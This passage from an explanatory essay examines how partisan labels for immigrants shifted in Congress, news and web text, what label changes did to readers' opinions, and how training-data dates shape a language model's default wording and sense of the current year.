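Subtraction would put "American people" first of the three phrases, with a difference of 100 uses. δ or ρ alone would put "oyster beds" first, based on three uses. The chi-square score and the z-score both put "death tax" first. In the real abortion speeches, adding the prior removed "the", "of" and "be" from the top of the Republican list and brought in "infant", "alive" and "brutal".

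### Guessing a speaker's party from one phrase

These scores rank phrases within a period. Comparing 1880 with 2010 takes a single number for each Congress. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, imagined an observer who knows how often each party uses every phrase, but starts with no idea which party a speaker belongs to. The observer hears one phrase, j. If the phrase makes up a share qⱼᴿ of Republican speech and qⱼᴰ of Democratic speech, the probability that the speaker is a Republican is

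ρⱼ = qⱼᴿ / (qⱼᴿ + qⱼᴰ)

Partisanship is the probability that the observer gives, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴿ ρⱼ + ½ Σⱼ qⱼᴰ (1 − ρⱼ)

It is 0.5 if the parties talk identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

The obvious way to estimate π is to put the observed shares into the formula, but this greatly exaggerates partisanship. Suppose the parties talk identically, each phrase occurs m times, and every use is equally likely to come from either party. Take any one use. It belongs to its own speaker's party for certain, and on average so do half of the other m − 1. The expected share of the phrase's uses that come from the speaker's own party is therefore

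[1 + (m − 1)/2] / m = ½ + 1/(2m)

If two parties use the same language, a listener who hears one phrase should have a 0.5 chance of guessing the speaker's party. Estimated from raw counts, however, that chance averages 1 for a phrase used once, 0.75 for a phrase used twice, and 0.505 for a phrase used a hundred times. The congressional data contain 508,352 different phrases and 287 million uses over 72 two-year Congresses, or about eight uses per phrase per Congress. At that rate, two parties with no difference in language would score about 0.56.

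The size of the error also depends on how much members spoke, so it varies from one Congress to another and can look like a historical trend. To check for this, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned party labels to speakers at random, so the correct estimate for every year was 0.5. With random labels, the simple estimate was still far above 0.5, and it rose and fell almost in step with the estimate from the real labels. Taken at face value, the simple estimate would have shown that politicians' language was much more partisan in the past than now. Jensen and colleagues had used an index they published in 2012 to conclude that polarization was once as high as today or higher, but that index failed the same test. Even discarding 99% of phrases did not remove the error. Dubossarsky and colleagues found a similar problem in embeddings when they shuffled text between decades.

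One remedy is to use different speakers to learn what a phrase signals and to test it. For each speaker i, Gentzkow and colleagues calculated ρ from everybody else's speech, written ρ₋ᵢ, and applied it to that speaker's own phrase shares qᵢ:

π = ½ × (average of qᵢ · ρ₋ᵢ over Republicans) + ½ × (average of qᵢ · (1 − ρ₋ᵢ) over Democrats)

If one senator made all three mentions of "oyster beds", the phrase doesn't count, because nobody else's speech shows which party tends to use it.

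They prefer another estimate, based on a model of how often each speaker uses each phrase. The model includes each phrase's general popularity, adjustments for the speaker's state, region, chamber, gender and majority status, and a party effect φ. Without the adjustments, a regional expression may look partisan only because one party wins more seats in that region. The fitting procedure adds a penalty proportional to |φ|, so φ stays at exactly zero unless a different value improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. When they assigned party labels at random, both corrected estimates stayed close to 0.5.

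### The rise after 1994

After this correction, the difference between the parties' language changes little for more than a century and then rises steeply. An observer who heard a one-minute speech (about 33 phrases) in the Congress of 1873–75 would have given the speaker's true party a probability of 54%. That probability was still only 57% in 1989–90, but it reached 73% by 2007–09. The rise began around the 1994 election, when Republicans led by Newt Gingrich won the House of Representatives for the first time in forty years.

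The rise came mostly from the parties using different words for the same topic, and much less from their discussing different topics. Immigration, crime and religion had the largest increases. A small minority of highly partisan phrases accounted for most of the change, while the great majority remained about as uninformative about a speaker's party as before.

Gentzkow and colleagues think new methods of persuasion are the most likely cause of the change, though they do not claim to have proved it. Luntz helped write the Republicans' 1994 platform and tested phrases on focus groups whose members turned dials as they listened. Democrats later tried to copy the approach. Television may have made a well-chosen phrase more valuable, but the House began televising its debates in 1979 and the Senate in 1986, too early for television alone to have caused the change. Disagreement alone cannot explain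 it either, because the parties' voting records were about as far apart in the late nineteenth century as they are today, even though their speech was more alike then.

When a model is trained on text from many decades, the same word can therefore be a poor clue to party in older documents and a good one in newer ones. It was much easier in 1985 than in 2008 to use a phrase from either party without sounding partisan.

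### 140 years of speeches about immigration

The partisanship measure cannot show whether a speaker was for or against something. Card, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Computational analysis of 140 years of US political speeches*, measured speakers' attitudes to immigration. They started with 17 million congressional speeches from 1880 to 2020, of which about 200,000 concerned immigration. Five research assistants labelled 7,626 passages as relevant or irrelevant, and the relevant ones as for immigration, against it or neutral. The researchers used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the rest.

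The classifier was right about relevance roughly 90% of the time but about tone only 65% of the time. In most of its errors, it confused neutral passages with one of the two sides, and the human annotators did not agree closely on tone. The overall trends are more reliable than any single label. Classifiers trained separately on the earlier and later speeches gave similar averages for the years in between, and the human labels alone showed a very similar pattern.

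From 1880 until the Second World War, speeches in Congress against immigration outnumbered those in favour. Speeches grew more favourable from 1940 to the late 1960s, and those in favour have outnumbered those against in almost every Congress since the early 1950s. A gap between the parties opened in the late 1970s and has widened steadily. Democrats are now more favourable than ever, while Republicans are about as negative as the average member was in the 1920s, when Congress imposed strict quotas.

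The parties diverged in tone on immigration well before they diverged in wording. Gentzkow and colleagues found that the language of immigration became sharply more partisan only after 2000. The two results are compatible because people can argue for opposite policies in the same vocabulary. In the 1980s and 1990s, the parties seem to have disagreed about immigrants while sharing many of the words for them, as Clinton's use of "illegal aliens" in 1995 suggests.

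Card and colleagues also identified the words that most influenced whether the classifier labelled a speech favourable or hostile. The hostile words included "alien", "aliens" and "illegal" for 1935–72, and "illegal" and "illegally" for 1973–2020. But "immigrants" was a favourable word in 1880–1934, as was "immigrant" in 1973–2020. Even the plainest noun available was associated with one side of the debate, at least in Congress. This reflects which speakers chose the word, and does not mean that listeners heard it as approval.

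Democrats used "Latino" far more than Republicans did, but both parties mentioned Mexico and Mexicans about equally often, at 3.7 and 3.5 times per 10,000 words. Speeches that mentioned Mexicans were much more negative than those about Italians. In the past two decades, Republicans have talked more about crime and legality, and Democrats more about families and contributions. A century earlier, the parties barely differed in this way.

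### Terms that changed sides

Gentzkow and colleagues list the most partisan phrases in every tenth Congress, with estimated uses per 100,000 phrases spoken by each party. Two of these phrases became more associated with the other party without acquiring an obvious new meaning. Democrats used "human rights" more in 1967–68, by 44 to 7, but Republicans used it more in 1987–88, by 101 to 78. Republicans used "minimum wage" more in 1987–88, by 37 to 19, but by 2005 it was on the Democratic list in the newspaper study.

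The use of some phrases seems to depend more on which party holds power than on ideology. Democrats said "American people" more often than Republicans in 1927–28 (91 to 51), 1987–88 (109 to 97) and 2007–08 (278 to 230), and Republicans said it more often in 2015–16 (327 to 205). Each time, the party that said it more did not hold the presidency. Monroe and colleagues found a similar reversal in Senate speeches about judges, with Democrats demanding a "vote" on nominees under Bill Clinton and Republicans doing so under George W. Bush.

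Events can change which party uses a word within a few years. In Senate speeches about defence between 1997 and 2004, Monroe and colleagues found that "Iraq" was fairly nonpartisan before the September 2001 attacks, became a Republican word afterwards, and then shifted towards the Democrats as the war's toll grew. By 2007–08 the Democratic rate for "war in Iraq" was 78, against 18 for Republicans. A model trained on text about Iraq up to 2002 would therefore have learned a party association that was wrong for the rest of the decade.

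"Illegal aliens" and "illegal immigration" were both among the top Republican phrases of 2005, and in 2007–08 Republicans used "illegal immigration" at a rate of 34, compared with 7 for Democrats. Together with Clinton's speech, this evidence weakly suggests that "illegal aliens" became a Republican marker in the decade after 1995. Other associations are temporary; "immigration reform" was partisan only for the short period when Congress was debating it.

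### Congress is not the web

This evidence concerns only the first of the four links from drift to default wording. The second link depends on the training text, and congressional speeches are a tiny part of that. News and web pages matter more, and their writers may not follow the parties' vocabulary closely. Monroe and colleagues quickly checked this with articles and transcripts about tax from 1999 and 2000. The odds of using Democratic rather than Republican terms were about 20% higher in the New York Times than in the Washington Times, and 63% higher on National Public Radio than on Fox News. They call this a toy example, and some of the words they counted, such as "flat", have many nonpartisan uses.

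In *When Words Divide*, Yitzchak, Lavie and Rabinovich (2026) studied about 85 million words from two left-leaning and two right-leaning Reddit communities between 2008 and 2023. They used the log-odds score to help choose 850 political words, then used embeddings to compare how each side used them in eleven successive periods. The two sides' usage moved apart for 119 words and closer together for only 5, while 566 showed no clear trend. At the significance level they used, chance would produce about 17 words in each direction if the words moved independently, so the imbalance is probably not due to chance. The words nearest to "lockdown" in the embeddings included "mandates" and "draconian" on the right, and "hospitalizations" and "precautions" on the left.

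The right-leaning communities supplied ten times as much text as the left-leaning ones, possibly because many Democrats used a larger general politics forum instead. Training a model on these pages would expose it to far more conservative than liberal usage, whatever the balance among Reddit's users or in the country. The amount of text also grew enormously over the years, and embedding distances are sensitive to the amount of text. Yitzchak and colleagues report that the imbalance between the two sides does not affect their results. But like Robinette and colleagues, they measure differences in the contexts in which words appear, not which side uses a word more.

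Television coverage has also become more partisan, though not on every channel. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) examined 408,464 episodes from six American channels between January 2013 and March 2025. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o score passages from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative), then trained another model on those scores to rate all the episodes. Between 2013–16 and 2017–20, the typical score moved from 46.1 to 34.3 at MSNBC, from 50.2 to 42.0 at CNN and from 68.6 to 74.9 at Fox News. The broadcast networks ABC, CBS and NBC stayed close to 50 throughout.

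These scores reflect much more than choice of label. Eight features, including criticism of each party, blame and inflammatory language, explain 73% of the variation, so a programme's score could become more partisan even if its labels stayed the same. Using the scores to study neutral wording is also circular, because 50 is whatever GPT-4o treats as neutral. Dutta and colleagues checked the scores against trained human raters and repeated the analysis with four other language models of differing political leanings. That makes it less likely that one model's politics produced the result, but all the judges were recent. If a phrase acquired a party association only after 2013, they may have scored a 2013 broadcast as partisan for using it, even though the audience would have found it ordinary.

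## What a change of label does to readers

A phrase can be associated with one party for decades without changing anyone's mind. If readers form the same opinions whichever label they see, a language model's default label matters much less. Studies of readers test what happens when a person reads the word. They do not test any of the four earlier links from drift to default wording.

### When the Associated Press dropped "illegal immigrant"

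In April 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose articles many American newspapers and broadcasters use, told its journalists to stop using "illegal immigrant", a term it had recommended until then. They could still write "illegal immigration" or say that someone had entered the country illegally.

Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, treated the decision as a natural experiment. Some newspapers had relied on AP articles far more than others, so the ban changed their language more. She compared how opinion changed in counties whose papers used a lot of AP copy with how it changed in counties whose papers used little. Anything that moved opinion equally across the country, such as a debate in Congress, drops out of this comparison. In simplified form, she estimated

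support = β × after × reliance + county + year + controls

where "after" is 1 once the ban is in force and 0 before it. The county and year terms absorb lasting differences between counties and changes common to all of them. Reliance is ln(a + √(a² + 1)), where a is the number of AP-sourced articles about immigrants per 1,000 articles. This behaves like a logarithm but also works when a is zero. A negative β means that support for a restrictive policy fell more where papers had used more AP copy.

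Newspapers often reprint AP articles without crediting the agency. Even among articles whose openings were almost identical to an AP dispatch, no more than 60% gave credit. Djourelova therefore counted an article as AP copy if it credited the agency or if more than half of its opening matched a dispatch from the previous day.

Before AP's ban, the average daily newspaper used "illegal immigrant" in 30% of its articles that mentioned immigrants, and afterwards in 16%. Some of that fall occurred at papers that didn't use AP. In *Media Persuasion through Slanted Language*, an earlier version of the study, Djourelova (2020) estimated that articles using the term fell by 28% at outlets that relied on AP, relative to other outlets. At print newspapers, this extra decline came almost entirely from reprinted articles, and the ban had no measurable effect on the papers' own reporting. AP's style rule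 thus changed the wording in hundreds of newspapers that may never have made such a decision themselves. In a word count of a news archive, the effect would look like many writers independently changing their usage.

Opinion also changed slightly. Djourelova used about 192,000 responses to a large election survey, in which 55% of respondents on average supported increasing border security. After the ban, support was 0.8 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of reliance on AP. The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) puts this drop at roughly 2% of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Since β was −0.0047, support in a county where a was 50 would have fallen about 2.2 points further than in a county whose papers used no AP copy.

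Several checks support the result. Opinion in the two kinds of county had moved roughly in parallel before the ban. Nine questions on other subjects, including abortion and health care, showed no effect. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that changed its wording later and more gradually, also showed no effect. The survey kept the phrase "illegal immigrants" throughout, so respondents were not reacting to a change in its questions. The effect was strongest among moderates, who presumably had less settled views, and in places with fewer immigrants, where people presumably had less first-hand experience.

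The evidence also has limits. The survey did not record which articles people had read, so Djourelova inferred their exposure from county newspaper circulation. When she divided counties at the median for reliance on AP, the result was significant only at the 10% level. With the full set of controls, local papers' use of the term had no overall relationship with opinion, and an effect appeared only when she isolated the changes caused by the AP ban. Papers may adjust their wording to suit their readers, which could hide an effect in the overall figures, but the finding still depends heavily on comparing counties by their reliance on AP. She found no effect on voting.

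The comparison may also understate the total change. Firsin (2026), in *Social networks and spread of immigration attitudes*, found that attitudes also improved in areas with many Facebook connections to the counties that the ban affected most. If so, the ban also affected some of the comparison counties. But Firsin studied the same ban, so this is not independent evidence that wording matters.

### Changing one word in a survey question

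Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, directly tested the labels and found almost no effect on average opinion. In November 2007 they asked 2,188 Americans about three policies: legalization, the DREAM Act (legal status for immigrants who had finished high school and gone on to college or the military) and an end to automatic citizenship for babies born to immigrants without legal status. The questions called immigrants "illegal", "undocumented" or "unauthorized", with the label chosen at random for each respondent. The differences between labels were far from statistically significant (p = 0.78 for legalization and 0.82 for each of the other two policies).

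Describing the policy differently had a much larger effect. Replacing "amnesty" with an "opportunity to eventually become legal citizens" raised support by 17% of the scale's full range. Mentioning that the immigrants had come as young children raised support for the DREAM Act by 9% of the range. But these phrases change the content as well as the connotation. For example, "amnesty" suggests there are no conditions, while an opportunity may come with some.

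Immigrants and their children did respond to the label, but not in the way campaigners against "illegal" would expect. First-generation immigrants were about 10 points more likely to give the DREAM Act their strongest support when the question said "illegal" than when it said "undocumented", perhaps because they were reacting against the word. Merolla and colleagues checked for differences by five personal characteristics on three policies, and with that many comparisons, this result may be due to chance.

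Other experiments disagree with each other. Djourelova's appendix converts their results to a common form, in which a negative number means that the label more favourable to immigrants led to less restrictive or less hostile views:

| Year of study | More favourable label | Less favourable label | Change in views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | undocumented workers | illegal aliens | −10.6% |
| 2011 | undocumented immigrants | illegal immigrants | no effect |
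| 2013 | undocumented or unauthorized immigrants | illegal immigrants | no effect |
| 2014 | undocumented immigrant | illegal immigrant | −8.1% |
| 2014 | illegal or undocumented immigrant | illegal alien | +12.7% |
| 2019 | undocumented immigrants | illegal immigrants | −9.1% |
| 2019 | immigrants | illegal immigrants | −29.1% |
| 2021 | Latino immigrants | undocumented Latino immigrants | −6.3% |

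The percentages are relative to the average answer with the less favourable label. The 2014 result for "illegal alien" is the most surprising, because the harshest label in the table produced milder views than the alternatives.

### Why the results differ

The 2007 experiment was too small to detect an effect of 0.8 points. Each label went to about 730 people. The published effect sizes imply that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.33 on a scale from −2 to 2, so the margin of error for the difference between two labels was about

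1.96 × 1.33 × √(2/730) ≈ 0.14

or 3.4% of the scale's range. The experiment makes a large effect from a single reading unlikely, but it cannot rule out a small one.

The two studies also covered different policies. Merolla and colleagues asked about legal status and citizenship, where Djourelova's evidence is weakest. Her estimates for granting legal status are not statistically significant in any year after the ban, but those for border security, fining employers and letting police question suspected unauthorized immigrants are each significant in at least two years.

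Repetition probably matters as well. A survey respondent sees a label a few times within minutes, while a newspaper reader may see it for years. In Djourelova's data, the effect on support for border security was not significant in 2013, became clear in 2014 and was still there in 2017. In her 2020 version, frequent readers accounted for the effect. Repeated exposure would produce this pattern, although neither study varied how often people saw a label.

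AP complied with the ban largely by leaving out direct references to legal status rather than substituting another label, so readers often learned less about the people in a story. In the 2019 study, replacing "illegal immigrants" with "immigrants" had about three times the effect of replacing it with "undocumented immigrants". The rest of AP's immigration coverage stayed much the same in volume, tone and similarity to each party's language. Even so, some of the change in opinion may have come from the missing information rather than the connotations of "illegal". A model that writes "immigrants" to avoid choosing between the two parties' labels would also leave out legal status.

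The date of an experiment may matter too, because "undocumented" was still rare in the news in 2007 and may not have had strong associations for most readers. Merolla and colleagues examined stories about immigrants without legal status from four newspapers and three cable channels between 2007 and 2011. Of these stories, 96% used "illegal", 3% used "undocumented" and 0.4% used "unauthorized". Even the New York Times used "illegal" in 96% of its stories, and in October 2012 its public editor defended "illegal immigrant" as "clear and accurate". If neutral wording means the wording of the mainstream press in those years, "illegal immigrant" was the neutral term.

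The noun "alien" separated conservative outlets from the rest. "Illegal alien" appeared in 36% of the Washington Times's stories about illegal immigration and in 1% of the New York Times's. Yet in other experiments, Merolla and colleagues found that "illegal alien" and "illegal immigrant" led to the same opinions on various policies. A term can therefore be a strong partisan marker without changing readers' opinions on policy. Readers may still take it as a sign of whose side the writer is on, but questions about policy do not measure that.

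### How readers judge the slant of AI answers

In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how politically slanted Americans think language models are. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 assessments. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. On 18 of the 30 questions, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports, people saw almost every model's answer as left-leaning. Google's Gemini models seemed the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Both companies have since released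 newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

The researchers also told models to take a neutral stance. The new answers expressed more ambivalence, and people rated them as more neutral. The improvement was greatest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

Westwood and colleagues did not separate the effect of word choice from that of content. The answers could differ in their arguments, facts and the side they favoured, as well as in vocabulary. The instruction to be neutral also changed the content, so Republicans may have preferred the new answers because those answers gave more weight to conservative arguments. An answer could call people "illegal aliens" and still seem left-leaning if it argued for giving them legal status. To measure the label's effect, researchers would have to change only the label in an answer and ask people from both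 parties to rate each version.

### Ratings of individual terms

A simpler test would be to ask people how neutral they find "illegal immigrant", "undocumented immigrant" and other terms in the same sentence. Djourelova asked about policies, as did Merolla and colleagues, and Westwood and colleagues asked about whole answers, so none of these studies provides such ratings. The word list that Baes and colleagues used contains ratings of how happy individual words make people feel, not how neutral they are. The Decision Lab's *Political Persuasion* cites a national survey by PACE (Philanthropy for Active Civic Engagement) on how Americans perceive civic language, but civic language is a different category from competing labels for the same group.

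If a neutral term is one that both parties find equally acceptable, identifying one would require ratings from both. The raters' ages would matter too, because someone who was following politics in 1995, when Bill Clinton used "illegal aliens", may find the phrase more ordinary than someone who first heard it from Republicans in the 2010s. If ratings of a term differed by age within each party, an average across all adults would combine judgements formed in different periods.

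## Which years a model's training text comes from, and which year the model behaves as if it were

Which political labels sound ordinary to a reader may depend on when that reader began following politics. A language model learns from text written in many periods, so it is not obvious which period its own wording will resemble. This depends on two of the four links from drift to default wording: whether a change in usage reaches the training text in quantity, and whether the model absorbs it. Researchers have studied these links using web pages, verb tenses, facts and opinion surveys, but none measured the connotations of political words, so any conclusion about political labels is an inference.

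### Web pages from 2013 to 2025

Much of the text in large training sets comes from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies part of the web and publishes the copies. Developers combine copies from different years, as *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) notes, and often treat the result as uniform.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three popular collections of training text built from Common Crawl: FineWeb-Edu (pages crawled from 2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). For each year, they measured the mix of subjects, the mix of parts of speech and the average document embedding, a rough indicator of what the documents are about. On all three measures, the text moved further from its 2013 starting point almost every year. Within a single collection, the average embedding eventually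 moved about as far as the distance between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013. Changes in filtering are an unlikely cause, because the quality scores of the selected pages stayed nearly constant in two of the collections and changed in the third only in its last two years.

Some of the change comes from which sites Common Crawl visits. In 2017 it added pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of different sites doubled in FineWeb-Edu and tripled in the other two collections, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. If the added sites used "undocumented immigrant" more often than the earlier ones, a word count by crawl year would show the term rising in 2017 even if no writer had changed their usage.

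Thomas and colleagues then tested whether the differences between years affect a model. For each collection, they trained a separate small model (411 million parameters) on each year's pages and tested it on every other year's. They measured loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Some years' text is easier to predict than others', so they subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

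ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

When a model was trained on text from one year and tested on text from another, its excess loss grew steadily with the gap between the two years in all three collections. The excess loss was also larger when the model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than the other way round. One likely reason is that a 2022 crawl includes many pages written in 2014, while a 2014 crawl cannot include anything written in 2022.

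Small models therefore absorb something about the period of their training text. But loss is an average over every word, and new names, subjects and page layouts would all raise it. A change in the preferred label for immigrants would barely change that average. The researchers did not look at individual political words.

### Old text in new crawls

A crawl's date is when Common Crawl copied a page, which may be decades after someone wrote it. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this mattered for an earlier generation of models. It distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a source that the model fits best.

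One study estimated a model's effective cutoff by measuring its perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. The effective cutoff was the month whose versions gave the lowest perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

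The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model fitted the versions from mid-2019 best. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its training data was from before 2023, mostly old versions that had come in with the web crawls. Another model, Falcon-RW, still fitted the versions from around January 2020 best even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, because other websites republish Wikipedia articles. Developers use software to remove duplicates, but it missed many copies that differed only slightly.

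Deliberate repetition, by contrast, moved a model's best fit to a later date. The Pile, an early open training set, included the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times, and models trained on it fitted that month closely. A model trained on a version of the Pile without the duplicates fitted an earlier date best.

Developers may have become better at removing duplicates since then, but the number of copies of a text can matter more than its date. If a training set includes many newspapers' reprints of Associated Press articles from before the 2013 ban, "illegal immigrant" gets more weight than the number of people who chose it would justify.

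### Machine-written text since 2022

Training data now also includes text written by chatbots. Thomas and colleagues ran a detector of AI-written text on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, but not on DCLM-Baseline, which ends too early. The estimated probability that a page was machine-written was flat until the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and then rose sharply. The frequency of four phrases typical of AI-written text also rose sharply: "delve", "as a large language model", "it's important to note" and "rich tapestry".

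Neither measure is reliable for a single page. Detectors make mistakes, people may have picked up "delve" from chatbots, and an article about chatbots may well quote "as a large language model". But both measures began rising at the same time, which makes a real increase likely. Most of the drift began years earlier, so machine-written text cannot explain all of it.

The increase matters for default wording because a model's wording can return as training data. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an article about immigration without saying which terms to use, then publishes the article with the chatbot's default terms. If a later crawl collects the article and a developer trains a new model on that crawl, the new model learns from the old model's default as another example of how people write.

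Suppose that human writers divide among three labels as in the earlier invented example, and that machines write a fifth of new text and always use "undocumented immigrant". The shares in the new text are then

- undocumented immigrant: 0.8 × 45% + 20% = 56%
- illegal immigrant: 0.8 × 40% = 32%
- unauthorized immigrant: 0.8 × 15% = 12%

A lead of 5 percentage points has become a lead of 24, although no human writer has changed their usage. The loop would also make the default slower to change. Let *m* be the machine-written share of new text, *a* the share of human uses that go to the current default and *b* the share that go to a rival term. The rival becomes the more common term in new text only if

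(1 − m) b > (1 − m) a + m, or b − a > m / (1 − m)

If *m* is 0.2, a model trained on the new text would switch to the rival only once the rival led by more than 25 points among human writers. Current usage would therefore change well before the model's default did.

Real conditions are less extreme. Users often supply a label in their request, different models may have different defaults, editors change what chatbots write, and training sets contain a lot of text from before 2022. No known study has measured this loop for a political label. It would also be hard to detect, because in a word count of the web, the label's growing use would look like a change in writers' preferences, much as with the AP's ban.

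### The current year according to verb tense

A crawl's date does not determine which year a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measures that year by giving base models prompts such as "In 1960 there", for every year from 1950 to 2050. It then compares the probability that the next word is in the past tense ("was" or "were") with the probability that it is in the present or future ("is", "are" or "will"). On average, these five words took more than 90% of the probability in every model, so other continuations could have little effect on the result.

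For early years, the models strongly favoured the past tense, and for late years the present or future. The researchers call the first year in which the present and future forms overtake the past forms the associative current year:

first y for which p(is, are, will | "In y there") > p(was, were | "In y there")

Across 13 base models, the year at which the model changed tense was on average 0.85 years from the training cutoff. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The change of tense was similar with other sentence openings and when the verb came before the year. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error to 0.75 years, but put one model's estimate five years too late.

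The associative year follows the training text closely. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model OLMo 2 in two stages, first on a large general collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. Between the stages, the associative year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each verb followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training text. The counts alone implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second.

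### The current year according to the model's own answer

Van Adrichem and colleagues also prompted the models in ten different ways to state the current year. The table compares the results for OLMo 2, with ranges where the two model sizes differ.

| | First pretraining stage | Second pretraining stage | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year mentioned most often in the data | 2008 | 2010 | 2023 |
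| Associative year | 2021–2022 | 2023–2024 | little change |
| Stated year | 2015–2016 | 2011–2016 | 2023 |

Before fine-tuning, the models gave the years they stated a probability of only 4–6%, and after the second stage the smaller model's answers varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning, both models answered 2023 every time, with a probability of more than 50%.

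To find out where that answer came from, the researchers altered the fine-tuning examples and trained the smaller model again. When they added 200 to every number that could be a year, the model gave the year as 2223. When they removed every example containing such a number, which left 76% of the data, it answered 2021 to every prompt that produced a year. Fine-tuning thus taught the model to settle on a single answer, and the years in the examples determined which one. If political labels behave the same way, a label that is common in a fairly small set of fine-tuning examples could displace one that was more common in pretraining, but nobody seems to have tested this.

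A system prompt can easily change the stated year. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the smaller model to expect a date in its system prompt, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. The model stated the year it was given in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched in only 1.7% and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A model told that the year is 1988 would therefore say so but still use the past tense for 2005.

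Some larger models were more flexible. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, the system prompt always changed the stated year, and it changed the associative year to the right one in 53.3% of cases. In the other models tested, the associative year matched in fewer than 40% of cases. All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may respond more fully to a date.

The year a model states and the year its verb tenses imply also seem to depend on different processes inside the model. In the larger OLMo 2 model, the researchers copied one component of its internal state from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another, and the verb tense changed to match. They found no component that consistently controlled the stated year. This is a reason to distrust a model's description of its own wording. A model may describe its terminology as that of 2026 because fine-tuning taught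 it to give that date, whatever period its vocabulary comes from.

### Why recent grammar need not mean recent vocabulary

A recent associative year does not show that a model's default words are also up to date. The tense test compares verbs only among sentences that mention the same year, so the amount of text about each year does not affect the result. Suppose a training set contains "In 2008 there" a million times, followed by a past-tense verb in 99% of cases, and "In 2024 there" ten thousand times, followed by a past-tense verb in 40%. A model that learned these proportions would treat 2008 as past and 2024 as present, even though the text about 2008 is a hundred times as common. This is how OLMo 2 could have an associative year of 2021 to 2024 when its pretraining data mentioned 2008 or 2010 most often.

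A question about immigration policy usually names no year, so the amount of text from each period does affect which label the model chooses.

Questions about recurring events are a closer parallel to this situation, because they too have several answers that were each correct at some time. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) points out that how often a model's training text mentions each US president can skew which one the model treats as current. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 18 such facts, including the host of the most recent Summer Olympics and the most recent winner of the Nobel Peace Prize. With each fact phrased in three ways, the OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was correct at their cutoff in 4% of cases, an outdated answer in 81%, and an answer that had never been correct in 15%. After fine-tuning, the models declined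 to answer 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%.

The same base models that used verb tenses as if it were 2023 or 2024 mostly named the winners and hosts of earlier years. If political labels behave more like these facts than like verb tenses, models would tend to default to older terms. The comparison is imperfect because each new Olympics makes the previous answer wrong on a known date, while people can keep using an old label indefinitely. Prize winners' names are also rare in training text, whereas labels for immigrants are common.

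### Which survey year a model's opinions match

Opinion surveys come closer to politics. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about religion, family, democracy and other subjects since 1981, in rounds called waves, and it repeats many questions from one wave to the next. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 75 questions that appeared in each of the three latest waves. They asked models what percentage of people would choose each answer, without giving a date, and compared the replies with the surveys using the score

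score = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of possible answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total movement along the answer scale needed to turn the model's percentages into the real ones. A perfect match scores 1. If a question has four answers and the model puts 30% of people one step too far along the scale, W is 0.3 and the score is 0.9.

GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 matched the newest wave best. Liu and colleagues graph the scores by wave without giving exact values, but they report that on a longer list of questions, GPT-5 averaged 0.862 across all 66 countries in the newest wave. They suggest that recent opinions dominate because the people who rate answers during post-training are alive now and because recent opinions are easier to find online, but they did not test either explanation.

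The comparison between waves covered only six countries for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. These countries were chosen because, in the newest wave, the model matched their answers about as well as the worldwide average of human answers did. This selection may favour the newest wave.

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested newer models on 40 countries that the survey had visited at least three times since about 1999. They named the country but not the year, and converted the answers to ten questions into a position on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a concern with physical and economic security to a concern with self-expression. They then looked for the survey wave closest to each model's answer in the 36 countries whose values had measurably changed:

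| Model | Countries where the newest wave was closest | Average lag behind the newest wave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36% | 7.0 years |
| GPT-5.5 | 42% | 6.0 years |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | about 57% | 4.7 years |
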